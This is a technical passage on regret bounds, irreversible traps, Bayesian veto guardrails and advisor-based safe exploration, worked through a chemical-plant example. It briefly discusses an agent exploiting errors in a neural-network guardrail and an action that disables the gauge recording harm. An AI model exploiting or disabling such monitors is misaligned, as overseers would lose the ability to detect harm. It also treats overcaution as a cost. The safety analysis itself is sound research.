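Phased Aggression needs a value for R before the run, but the right value depends on the data. Hedge's regret may be 186 on a hard sequence and 3 when one simulator is clearly best. With R = 3, the first phase would end once the recipe trailed by 6 instead of 372, but the baseline guarantee would fail on a hard sequence. COMPASS-Hedge, by Hu and colleagues, estimates R during the run, aiming to also keep Hedge's low regret when the losses have a gap.

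The algorithm starts with a regret budget $\hat R = 2$ and plays the mixture

$$\alpha \times \text{Hedge} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{baseline}, \qquad \alpha = 1/\hat R.$$

After each round it computes two quantities, both counted from the last restart:

- Hedge's regret to the best hypothesis. If this exceeds $\hat R$, the budget was too small. The algorithm doubles it, repeatedly if necessary, until it covers the observed regret. A new stage then begins, with α back at 1 divided by the new budget.
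- The baseline's regret to the best hypothesis. If this exceeds $2\hat R$, the baseline has done badly enough for the learner to rely on it less. A new phase begins within the same stage, and α becomes $2^{k-1}/(\hat R + 1)$ in phase k, up to a maximum of 1.

Either change restarts Hedge from equal weights. Otherwise Hedge makes its usual update with the decreasing learning rate 2√(ln N/n), where n is the number of rounds since the last restart.

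Within a stage the accounting is the same as in Phased Aggression. Phase k can add at most $2^{k-1}$ to the baseline regret, and a completed phase changes it by at most $-2^{k-1} + 2$. The extra 2 per phase leaves a total of order ln T for each stage. The budget at least doubles with every new stage, and Hedge's regret can't exceed T, so there are also at most order ln T stages. Hu and colleagues multiply the two and obtain these bounds:

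| Comparison | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| To the baseline | (ln T)² |
| To the best hypothesis, worst case | √(T ln N) (ln T)² |
| To the best hypothesis, independent losses with gap Δ | (ln N)(ln T)²/Δ |

The abstract describes the baseline regret as constant "up to logarithmic factors", but the theorem's bound grows as (ln T)². The proof seems to support a smaller bound, of order ln T. It derives an extra 2α per completed phase, then rounds this up to 2. Without the rounding, these terms would add up to a constant for each stage, because α roughly doubles from phase to phase.

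With all constants set to 1, the worst-case bound for the plant is about 22,000, more than any learner could lose in 10,000 rounds. Hu and colleagues attribute the logarithmic factors to the search for the right budget and leave open whether a Prod-style update could avoid them. Engineers who care only about the worst case and the baseline don't need that search, and (A,B)-Prod gives them better guarantees on both.

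The worst-case bound also assumes that the environment reacts only mildly to the learner. The expected loss of any hypothesis in round t, given the past, may differ by at most $\varepsilon_t$ between any two possible histories, and the sum of $\varepsilon_t$ over any n consecutive rounds must be at most a constant times √n. With a constant of 1, $\varepsilon_t$ can average 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. The environment may remember every past round, as long as its reactions stay within this limit. If the sum grows as $n^\gamma$ with γ between 1/2 and 1, the worst-case regret rises to order $T^\gamma$, apart from logarithmic factors. The baseline guarantee does not need the assumption of mild reactions. The bound for losses with a gap requires a single best hypothesis.

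Hu and colleagues ran COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with a market index fund as the baseline. It stayed close to the fund while two versions of Hedge fell well behind, but this is only one historical sequence. They also tested it for 50,000 rounds against a synthetic opponent, where its regret grew roughly as √T. For that test they ended a phase when the baseline trailed by $0.1\hat R$ instead of $2\hat R$. Hedge may be behind the baseline at that point, so the argument that each completed phase yields a gain no longer applies, and the test is not evidence for the baseline guarantee.

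### What a limit on the total allows

All these methods require knowing what the other choices would have lost. A learner that sees only its own results has to leave the baseline to find out whether something else is better, and it may lose up to 1 on each attempt. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that, in this setting, constant regret to a single fixed action forces regret of order T to some other action in the worst case. Work on conservative bandits relaxes the requirement, so that the learner only has to keep a fixed share of the baseline's reward. If the baseline earns 0.6 per round and the share is 99%, the learner may fall 60 behind over 10,000 rounds, and this allowance grows with the number of rounds.

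A learner can cause a disaster even if its regret against the baseline is at most 1.39. The loss in each round is between 0 and 1, so one round can add at most 1 to the regret. If a loss of 1 stands for $10 million in damage, the bound allows $13.9 million more damage than the baseline, which is enough for one such accident. A learner that has so far lost less than the baseline could have several accidents and stay within the bound. Also, the bound is on expected loss, so it permits a small chance of a much larger loss.

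An irreversible accident adds little to baseline regret. If a pressure vessel cracks and every setting, including the recipe's, then loses 1 per round, the learner and the baseline have equal losses in every later round. The crack therefore adds at most 1 to the baseline regret, no matter how much lower the recipe's losses would have been in an undamaged plant.

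## What can the learner rule out when a mistake cannot be undone?

If regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment rather than the recipe, a learner that cracks the pressure vessel loses everything the plant would have earned from then on. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep this regret low, even with only two hypotheses.

### A choice between two environments

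Kosoy shows this with an example. In the first environment, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The second environment is the same with the two actions swapped. The learner knows both environments but not which one it is in.

Let p be the probability that the learner's first action is b. In the first environment, it enters the trap with probability p and loses the reward of all T rounds. In the second, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p. Dividing the regret by T gives

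$$\frac{\text{regret}_1}{T} \ge p, \qquad \frac{\text{regret}_2}{T} \ge 1 - p.$$

The two right-hand sides sum to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two environments.

The learning rate makes no difference, because the learner has no evidence before its first action. After that action it knows which environment it is in, and its total log loss as a forecaster is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

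Knowing that one environment is more likely lowers the learner's average regret, but that regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the first environment has 99% of the prior weight, the learner should take action a, and its regret averaged over the prior is 1% of T, or 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million.

Most regret bounds exclude this example by assumption. In an episodic problem with 100 episodes of 100 rounds and a reset after each episode, a learner that guesses wrong loses 100 in the first episode and then chooses correctly in the other 99. Some episodic bounds don't assume resets, but they compare the learner in each episode with the best policy from the learner's current state. A trap then adds to regret only in the episode in which the learner enters it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments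 eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

Other bounds assume there are no traps. Muehlebach and colleagues, for example, require a finite cost-to-go in every state. If the learner in the example could always get back from the bad state within ten rounds, its regret would be at most about ten.

Requiring only good performance in the long run doesn't avoid the danger either. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best possible value over time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption about the rewards, such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, then either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

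Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. A learner can still aim for a goal weaker than low regret: avoiding, with high probability, every action that is dangerous according to the true hypothesis. To do so, it must be confident that it hasn't dismissed the true hypothesis.

### How low can the weight of the truth fall?

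Suppose the true environment is on the list, all N hypotheses start with weight 1/N, and the learner updates by Bayes' rule. Write $w_t(*)$ for the weight of the true hypothesis after t rounds. Its inverse, $1/w_t(*)$, starts at N. When the learner observes y in round t, the update multiplies this inverse by

$$\frac{\sum_j w_{t-1}(j)\, p_j(y)}{p_*(y)},$$

where each probability also depends on the history and the latest action. The observation comes from the true environment, so the average of this factor is

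$$\sum_{y:\,p_*(y)>0} p_*(y)\,\frac{\sum_j w_{t-1}(j)\, p_j(y)}{p_*(y)} = \sum_{y:\,p_*(y)>0}\;\sum_j w_{t-1}(j)\, p_j(y) \le 1.$$

The true probability cancels, leaving the total probability that the mixture gives to a set of outcomes, which can't exceed 1. So whatever has happened so far, the expected next value of $1/w_t(*)$ is no higher than its present value. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

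A non-negative supermartingale rarely rises far above its starting value. Imagine stopping the run as soon as $1/w_t(*)$ reaches 1/θ, for some discard threshold θ. The expected value at the stopping time is still at most N. If the process reaches 1/θ with probability q, that expected value is also at least q/θ, so q is at most θN. This is Ville's inequality, and here it means that

$$P\big(w_t(*) \le \theta \text{ in any round } t\big) \le \theta N.$$

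The bound covers the whole run, even if the run never ends. It holds no matter how the learner chooses its actions, and it doesn't require independent data or a trap-free environment. The same product θN appears in Kosoy's regret bound for a learner with an advisor.

For 1,000 simulators and a failure probability of 0.01, the threshold is θ = 0.00001. A false simulator is sure to be below this threshold once its total log loss exceeds that of the true one by ln 100,000 = 11.5 nats. If the pressure rises in half of all rounds, a simulator that always gives a rise a probability of 0.8 reaches this gap after about 52 rounds on average, and one that always gives it a probability of 0.55 takes about 2,300. With a million simulators, the threshold is 0.00000001 and the required gap is 18.4 nats, so the gap again grows only logarithmically with the number of simulators.

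The argument holds for any learning rate η up to 1. A lower rate only slows the removal of false hypotheses, and η = 1/2 doubles the evidence needed to 23 nats. Above 1, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose B is correct among the earlier simulators A, B and C, which give a pressure rise probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. At θ = 0.00001, the guarantee limits the probability of removing B to 0.00003. With η = 5, B falls below the threshold if the first five observations are all rises, which happens in one run in 32.

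The bound also cannot be much tighter in general. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example that nearly reaches it. In the plant, suppose the true simulator assigns a probability of 0.01 to an alarm in the first round, while the other 999 assign it a probability of 1. After that, all 1,000 simulators make the same predictions. In 1% of runs the alarm sounds, and the true simulator's weight falls to 0.00001001 and stays there.

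### Vetoing actions

The controller can restrict itself to actions that are safe under every hypothesis with a weight above θ. With probability at least 1 − θN, the true hypothesis has a weight above θ in every round, so this controller never takes an action that is unsafe in the true environment.

Safety is usually a matter of degree, so the rule needs to allow an action only if its chance of harm is at most C under every remaining hypothesis. These small risks add up, so the chance of any harm in T rounds is at most θN + TC. To keep the second term at 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, C has to be one in a million.

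The factor N in the failure probability comes entirely from discarding hypotheses. If the controller kept all 1,000 simulators and rejected any action that at least one of them predicted to be unsafe, the true simulator would always be among those checked, however long the list. *CIVeX* (2026), a method for checking the actions of language-model agents, applies this to a finite list of candidate causal graphs. It estimates the benefit of an action under each graph and acts only if no graph's lower confidence bound is negative. Each bound may fail with probability α, but only a failure of the true graph's bound can lead to harm, so the overall risk is still α. If the method instead acted whenever at least one graph's bound was nonnegative, a failure of any of the K bounds could cause a mistake, and each bound would need the stricter level α/K.

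These guarantees limit the chance that the controller acts and causes harm, but not the chance of harm given that it acts, as both *CIVeX* and *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) stress. Suppose the remaining simulators block the high valve setting in 98% of runs. A failure probability of 1% would then allow the setting to crack the vessel in half of the runs in which the controller uses it.

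### A cautious but plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues ask whether a rule like this, which they call a guardrail, could stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions. They study two versions. To find a single hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, the version for independent data multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the chance of harm under that hypothesis and picks the one with the largest product. The chance of harm under the chosen hypothesis is then used as the estimate.

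The table applies this to one action with three hypotheses left.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

The search picks hypothesis 2 and estimates the risk at 20%. The ordinary Bayesian average would be 11.6%, and the veto rule would use the highest value, 50%.

To see when the search is safe, let $w_*$ and $r_*$ be the weight and the chance of harm for the true hypothesis, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde r$ those for the hypothesis with the largest product. If the true hypothesis has the highest weight, then

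$$w_*\,\tilde r \ge \tilde w\,\tilde r \ge w_*\, r_*,$$

so the estimate $\tilde r$ is at least as high as the true risk. With independent data and distinct hypotheses, the truth does eventually take the lead and keep it. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes. If hypothesis 3 in the table is true, the search gives 20% for an action with a 50% chance of harm. A guarantee that starts only once the learner has found the truth is of little use when the very first valve setting could crack the vessel.

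A controller's readings also depend on its earlier actions, and those actions may not distinguish the true hypothesis from its rivals, so the true hypothesis may never have the largest weight. For this general case, Bengio and colleagues use the supermartingale bound. One way to apply it is to divide the largest product by the failure probability times the starting weight of the true hypothesis. For the table, with equal starting weights and a failure probability of 0.01, this gives 0.06/0.0033 = 18, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

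Their stronger bound uses the highest chance of harm among the plausible hypotheses, as the veto rule does. They find the plausible hypotheses by ranking them all by weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and those ranked above it. This set includes every hypothesis with a weight of at least α, and sometimes others. For a finite list with equal starting weights, a plain threshold on weight gives the same guarantee and never blocks more actions.

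The plausible set can also protect the instruments that record harm. Suppose one simulator counts a round as harmful when the vessel is over its pressure limit, and another when the gauge shows that it is. As long as the gauge works, both make the same predictions, so the evidence favours neither and both stay in the plausible set with high probability. If an action disabled the gauge, later readings would wrongly support the second simulator. But if the first simulator also treats disabling the gauge as harmful, its veto can stop the controller before it first disables the gauge.

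### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit game in which too high a reward causes harm. A player chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. Each option has ten known features, each either 0 or 1, and its average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden pattern. The 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely at the start. Every reward includes random noise, and if a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best option, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

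The experiment used 10,000 games for each guardrail and several values of the allowed risk C. A guardrail that knew the hidden pattern almost eliminated explosions when C was small. At C = 0.1 it allowed many, which is not surprising, since taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The plausible-set guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The search for a single cautious hypothesis was about as restrictive as a low α. It was used here even though the data were not independent.

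The experiment therefore doesn't show that the theorem gives a useful guardrail. With 1,024 hypotheses, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is 1,024α, which is above 1 for any α greater than about 0.001. In a separate test without vetoes, when α was large, the estimates exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but this result came from the less dangerous actions. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

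Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because a simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still wrongly rate harmless actions as harmful. Computation is another obstacle. A controller can check 1,000 simulators one by one, but for a very large family of hypotheses it would have to estimate their weights and search for the pessimistic ones while running. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do this, but the networks would make errors that an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit. They also leave open how to work with hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and how to turn a definition of harm written in ordinary language into a probability.

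### Harm that nobody has defined

A veto needs each hypothesis to include a chance of harm, but the earlier method of Cohen and Hutter can avoid a disaster that nobody has described in advance. Their agent selects hypotheses in order of weight, heaviest first, until they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. If another policy looks much better, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero, the agent may let an advisor choose.

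The proof compares the true environment with a second environment that is identical until some event E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. By the supermartingale bound, the true environment rarely loses much weight, so the second rarely does either. If β is close enough to 1, the second environment stays among the hypotheses considered, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the advisor.

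If w is the starting weight of the truth and the twin's starting weight is c times as large, the agent never causes E for the first time with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

Suppose the plant's engineers add a copy of each of their 1,000 simulators, identical except that opening a certain relief valve ends all reward. If all 2,000 simulators start with equal weight, a failure probability of 0.01 requires β = 0.999995.

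The list must already contain the twins of events that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter guarantee this by including every environment that a computer can simulate within some limit on time and memory. That makes the list infinite and the agent impossible to run except in very simple cases. The theorem also covers every event that a program within those limits can detect, harmful or not, so the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to do something harmless or useful.

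### Plausible models with a fallback

In the two-environment example, each hypothesis has half the weight and rules out one of the actions, so the learner has no action left to take. A practical system needs an option known from the start to be safe. Recent work on safe exploration combines such an option with a set of plausible models, usually a continuous family rather than a finite list.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study a system that runs without resets. Their learner estimates the next state for every state and input, with an error margin around each estimate. A model is plausible if it stays within all these margins, and with high probability the true model remains plausible throughout. The learner starts in a known safe set, where a given controller can keep the system indefinitely under every plausible model.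 It follows a plan only if, under every plausible model, the plan respects the safety limits and ends in the safe set.

The learner explores by choosing a plan that would reach a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. If the system gets there, the learner takes a useful measurement. If it ends up somewhere else, the learner finds out that the model was wrong along the way. Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration ends after a finite number of such plans, once no informative state is safely reachable. Their SageDynX algorithm stops earlier, when it can show that its policy is close to the best one it could find.

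"Best" here means best among the safe policies that the learner can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies. Suppose valve settings up to 0.5 and above 0.7 are safe, but those in between would crack the vessel. A controller that starts at 0.3 will never learn that 0.9 is safe, even if 0.9 gives a far higher reward. The guarantee also requires bounded noise, a known limit on how complicated the true dynamics are, and a learner that can steer between any two states in the safe set.

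Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a trusted policy as the fallback. Before each action, their SOOPER algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then switches to the trusted policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 6. If it proposes a cautious valve setting with an estimate of 3, the total is 9, so it may use that setting. If it proposes a bold setting with an estimate of 5, the total is 11, so it switches to the trusted policy instead.

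With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its bound depends on how much the learner can find out about the dynamics from the data, and this quantity replaces ln N. Wendl and colleagues also trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive around obstacles. In five repetitions, it stayed within its safety limit and ended with about twice the reward of the trusted policy.

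This result requires resets, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single uninterrupted run to future work. Their limit on expected cost also permits an occasional crash. The table compares what the four approaches protect.

| Source | Plausible set | If no new action is acceptable | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Heaviest hypotheses, up to a share β | Ask an advisor | The first occurrence of an event |
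| Bengio and colleagues | Hypotheses with enough weight | Not specified; the test game ends | The chance of harm from each action |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Dynamics within error margins | Stay in or return to the safe set | Every state in a single run |
| Wendl and colleagues | Dynamics within error margins | Switch to the trusted policy | Expected cost in each episode |

A newer proposal relies on the Bayesian average instead of the worst plausible case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the predicted probability of harm from an action with the probability if the system abstains, since doing nothing can also be risky. If the difference is too large, the system gives no answer, which can trigger a safe fallback. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 that predicts certain harm would lead the veto rule to block the action,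 but it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the average. The safety guarantee is also relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the true environment, and it excludes harm that results from too little data.

### When caution never ends

The supermartingale bound fails if the true environment is not on the list. In the earlier example with only simulators A and C on the list and a true probability of 0.5, C's weight is below 0.00001 once rises outnumber falls by nine. The chance of this happening within 100 rounds is 37%, whereas the weight of a true hypothesis on a list of two would have at most a 0.002% chance of ever falling that low. If C is the only simulator that predicts a crack at the high valve setting, the controller loses its only warning when C's weight falls this far.

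Even when the true environment is among the candidates, the learner may remain cautious forever. Suppose one of the 1,000 simulators wrongly predicts that the high setting cracks the vessel, and all of them make the same predictions for the low setting. The veto keeps the controller at the low setting, where no reading can distinguish the false simulator from the others. With the earlier rewards of 0.6 and 0.9, the controller forgoes 0.3 every round for as long as the plant runs.

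If the false simulator were even slightly wrong about the low setting, the veto would eventually end. If it gave a pressure rise a probability of 0.55 when the true probability was 0.5, the controller would need about 2,300 rounds to discard it and would forgo about 690 in the meantime. Whether the veto ends therefore depends on whether safe actions provide any evidence against the pessimistic hypotheses. A longer list of hypotheses adds little to the evidence needed to discard each false one, but a single extra hypothesis can block an action that all the others allow. If no safe action can rule out that hypothesis, the evidence has to come from outside, for example from an advisor who knows which actions are safe.

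## What does it cost to ask an advisor before a risky action?

The plant's operator could rule out the false simulator that keeps the controller at the low valve setting. If an operator who would never crack the vessel uses the high setting, the simulator that predicts a crack there must be wrong. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is based on this idea. The learner normally chooses its own actions but can delegate any single action to an advisor, and theorems bound both its regret and the number of times it delegates.

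The method comes from a series of forum posts. In an early variant, only the advisor saw the rewards, and the optimal action had to be the one the advisor was most likely to take. In 2017, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* let the learner see the rewards too, which allowed much weaker assumptions about the advisor. The upper bound on total regret over H rounds rose from order H^(2/3) to order H^(3/4). The 2019 paper keeps this rate and shows how regret depends on the number of hypotheses N, the advisor's quality and the loss from ordinary mistakes.

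### A sane advisor

Each hypothesis now consists of a model of how the plant's state changes and a policy $\upsilon_k(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability that the advisor would choose action $a$ in state $s$. The true hypothesis must be right about both. The learner sees the state in every round, and all the hypotheses share a known reward function with rewards between 0 and 1.

With discount factor γ, the learner has an effective horizon of about H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The best value it can get from state s is

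$$V(s, \gamma) = (1-\gamma) \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n r_n\Big],$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, V approaches the best long-run average reward. An action is safe if it doesn't lower the expected value of this limit. Cracking the vessel is unsafe, because it lowers the long-run average from 0.9 to 0. Shutting the plant down for a week is safe in this sense, since a week's production makes no difference to the long-run average.

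Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor takes only safe actions.
- The advisor takes some optimal action with a probability above ε. ("Optimal" means best for every γ close enough to 1.)

An operator who picks at random among four safe valve settings meets both conditions for any ε below 0.25. If the best setting earns 0.9 and the four settings average 0.5, a controller that always asked this operator would earn 0.4 less per round, on average, than the best setting, and this gap would never shrink. The learner therefore has to perform much better than its advisor.

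Safety is also relative to what is possible. If every setting has the same 1% chance of cracking the vessel, all of them count as safe, because the benchmark policy can't avoid that risk either.

### When the learner asks

All N hypotheses start with weight 1/N. The learner then works in intervals of L rounds (Kosoy writes T for this length):

1. At the start of an interval, the learner draws one hypothesis according to the weights, as in Thompson sampling.
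2. In each round, it looks up an action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis and that the advisor in that hypothesis takes with a probability above ε.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis that still has positive weight. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking the action in the current state, the learner lets the advisor act instead. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
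4. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if the advisor acted, the advisor's choice.
5. It sets every weight below the discard threshold θ to zero and rescales the rest. (The paper's symbol for θ is η, but it is not a learning rate.)

If the learner discards the drawn hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that all the remaining hypotheses allow. If there is no such action, it asks the advisor.

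The check in step 3 uses only the learner's hypotheses about what the advisor might do, without consulting the real advisor. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is safe, because the real advisor might take it. Each hypothesis therefore has to specify the advisor's policy instead of the chance of harm, which a veto would need.

In Kosoy's example with two environments, one action is a trap, but the learner doesn't know which. A single request to the advisor is enough to find out. Whichever hypothesis the learner draws, the advisor has zero probability of taking the proposed action under the other one. The learner asks, the advisor takes the safe action, and the probability of the false hypothesis drops to zero.

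The false simulator in the plant takes a little longer to eliminate. Suppose the other 999 simulators give the operator a 10% chance of using the high setting on each request, and the false one gives no chance. The controller will need about ten requests on average before the operator uses the high setting, which eliminates the false simulator.

### Why the learner stops asking

The number of requests is limited because each one is expected to give the learner a minimum amount of information, and the learner needs only ln N in total to identify the true hypothesis.

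Suppose the learner has drawn hypothesis i, which proposes action a, and hypothesis j blocks it. Hypothesis i gives the advisor a probability above ε of taking a, while j gives it zero. Both have a weight of at least θ, because the learner has discarded everything below that. Let $\bar\upsilon$ be the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts of the advisor's choice. The information that the learner expects from seeing the choice is

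$$I = \sum_k w(k)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\upsilon_k \,\|\, \bar\upsilon).$$

This can't be close to zero, because $\bar\upsilon$ can't be close to both i and j. Take ε = 0.1, and let m be the probability that $\bar\upsilon$ gives to action a. If m is above 0.0373, then j, which gives it zero, has a divergence from the average of at least

$$\ln \frac{1}{1 - 0.0373} = 0.038.$$

If m is at most 0.0373, then i, which gives it more than 0.1, has a divergence of at least

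$$0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.0373} + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.9627} = 0.038.$$

In both cases a hypothesis with a weight of at least θ contributes at least 0.038θ to I. The value 0.0373 is the one that makes the two limits equal. For general ε below 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, the same argument gives

$$I \ge \theta \ln\!\big(1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon - 1}\big) \ge \frac{\theta\,\varepsilon}{e}.$$

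All the requests together can supply at most ln N of expected information, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{requests}] \le \frac{\ln N}{\theta \ln\!\big(1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon - 1}\big)} \le \frac{e \ln N}{\theta\, \varepsilon}.$$

The limit covers the entire infinite run but excludes one rare kind of request, which the learner makes when it has discarded the drawn hypothesis and the remaining ones do not agree on any action. Any action the advisor then takes rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner makes at most N − 1 such requests. Kosoy uses the same information bound for both kinds of request.

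The argument treats the weights as a correct Bayesian posterior, but they stop being one when the learner discards a hypothesis by setting a weight below θ to zero. Kosoy therefore analyses an imaginary environment with an extra signal that reveals the true hypothesis whenever the learner is about to discard it. The weights then remain a correct posterior, and the real run differs from the imaginary one only if the learner discards the true hypothesis. Each discarded hypothesis has a probability below θ of being true, and the learner can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses before only one is left. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is therefore at most θ(N − 1), averaged over which hypothesis is true.

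For the real environment, the theorem limits the chance of a large number of requests. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the probability of more than K requests is at most

$$C\left(\theta N + \frac{\ln N}{K\theta}\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\Big)\right)$$

for some constant C. The |A| is there because the proof needs ε to be below 1/|A|. An advisor who meets the conditions for a large ε also meets them for a smaller one, so the proof can always lower ε to that level.

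### Where the regret comes from

Regret here is the best possible discounted value minus the learner's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kosoy proves that if γ is close enough to 1, the average regret over the N hypotheses is at most

$$C\left(\theta N + \frac{t}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,L \ln N}{\theta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,L \ln N}{\theta^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\Big)\right).$$

The θN term is the regret from discarding the true hypothesis. Once that hypothesis is gone, an unsafe action can pass the check, and the learner may lose everything from then on. The regret is then 1, so the term equals the probability that this happens.

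The number t measures how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. If t = 10, such a mistake loses roughly as much as ten rounds of full reward. It comes from the largest rate at which V changes with γ, and it is small when the plant settles quickly under the best policy. When the learner draws a new hypothesis, its actions under the old one may have left the plant in a poor but recoverable state. The learner draws a new hypothesis about 1/((1 − γ)L) times within the horizon and loses about (1 − γ)t on the normalised scale each time, for a total of t/L. Longer intervals reduce this loss because the learner switches less often.

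The square root comes from the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses while learning. If drawing the true hypothesis would have earned more in an interval, the rewards in that interval must give some information about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy shows that this information is at least 2θ times the square of the average reward lost. The information ratio is therefore at most 1/(2θ) per interval, and the rest of the argument is Russo and Van Roy's.

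The last term is the regret from asking the advisor. An advisor may choose a safe but poor action, so Kosoy's proof counts all L rounds of an interval as lost whenever this could happen. The number of requests is of order ln N/(θε), which gives one factor of 1/θ. The other factor comes from a comparison with a learner that draws the true hypothesis in the current interval. The proof limits requests only for the actual learner, which draws the true hypothesis with a probability of at least θ. Requests can therefore be up to 1/θ times as frequent in the intervals when it does so as they are on average, and the proof allows for this worst case.

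### Choosing the discard threshold

A high threshold θ makes the learner more likely to discard the truth, while a low one makes it keep asking about hypotheses that are almost certainly false. The interval length L involves a similar tradeoff between the cost of switching and the cost of asking. To find good values, set the three largest terms equal. Write B for 1/ε + |A|. Making θN equal to t/L gives L = t/(θN), and substituting this into the cost of asking gives

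$$\theta N = \frac{(1-\gamma)\, t\, B \ln N}{\theta^3 N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{\big((1-\gamma)\, t\, B \ln N\big)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The average regret is then of order

$$\theta N = \sqrt{N}\, \big((1-\gamma)\, t\, B \ln N\big)^{1/4}.$$

The square-root term is smaller by a factor of √(NB), so it hardly matters. Kosoy uses t + 1 instead of t, which keeps the formulas usable when t is zero.

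Regret per round therefore falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4), or H^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long has a tenth of the regret per round. Multiplying by H gives the H^(3/4) rate for total regret. The number of requests is proportional to 1/θ, so it grows as H^(1/4), much more slowly than the number of rounds.

Suppose the plant has only N = 10 simulators and four valve settings, with ε = 0.1, t = 10 and 1 − γ = 10⁻⁸. The horizon is 100 million rounds, or about three years at one round per second. With C = 1, the formulas give θ = 0.0134 and L = 75. The table compares this threshold with three others, using the best L for each.

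| θ | L | Discarding the truth | Switching | Learning | Asking | Limit on average regret | Limit on expected requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 28 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 12,100 |
| 0.0134 | 75 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 4,500 |
| 0.03 | 167 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 2,000 |
| 0.08 | 446 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 760 |

The last column uses the explicit limit from the information argument. The theorem's simpler expression, (ln N)B/θ, gives about 2,400 for θ = 0.0134, but only because it leaves out a constant.

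As long as the learner doesn't discard the true environment, the limit is 4,500 requests in 100 million rounds, which is very low, at about one request every 22,000 rounds. The chance of more than 45,000 requests is at most about 22%, including 12 percentage points for the possibility that the learner discards the true environment.

The regret limit of 0.41 is much less impressive. Its three largest terms contribute about 0.13 each. With the constants from Kosoy's proof instead of C = 1, the limit is about 0.65, which is higher than the loss of 0.4 from always asking the random operator. For the 10,000-round runs considered earlier, (1 − γ)^(1/4) is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the limit with C = 1 is 4.1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1.

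A larger θ might be reasonable if it is important to limit requests to the advisor, because raising θ from 0.0134 to 0.03 barely changes the regret bound and cuts the bound on requests by more than half. But it also more than doubles the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, which in the real plant could mean a cracked vessel. Engineers who care more about such accidents than about average reward should choose a θ lower than the value that minimizes the regret bound.

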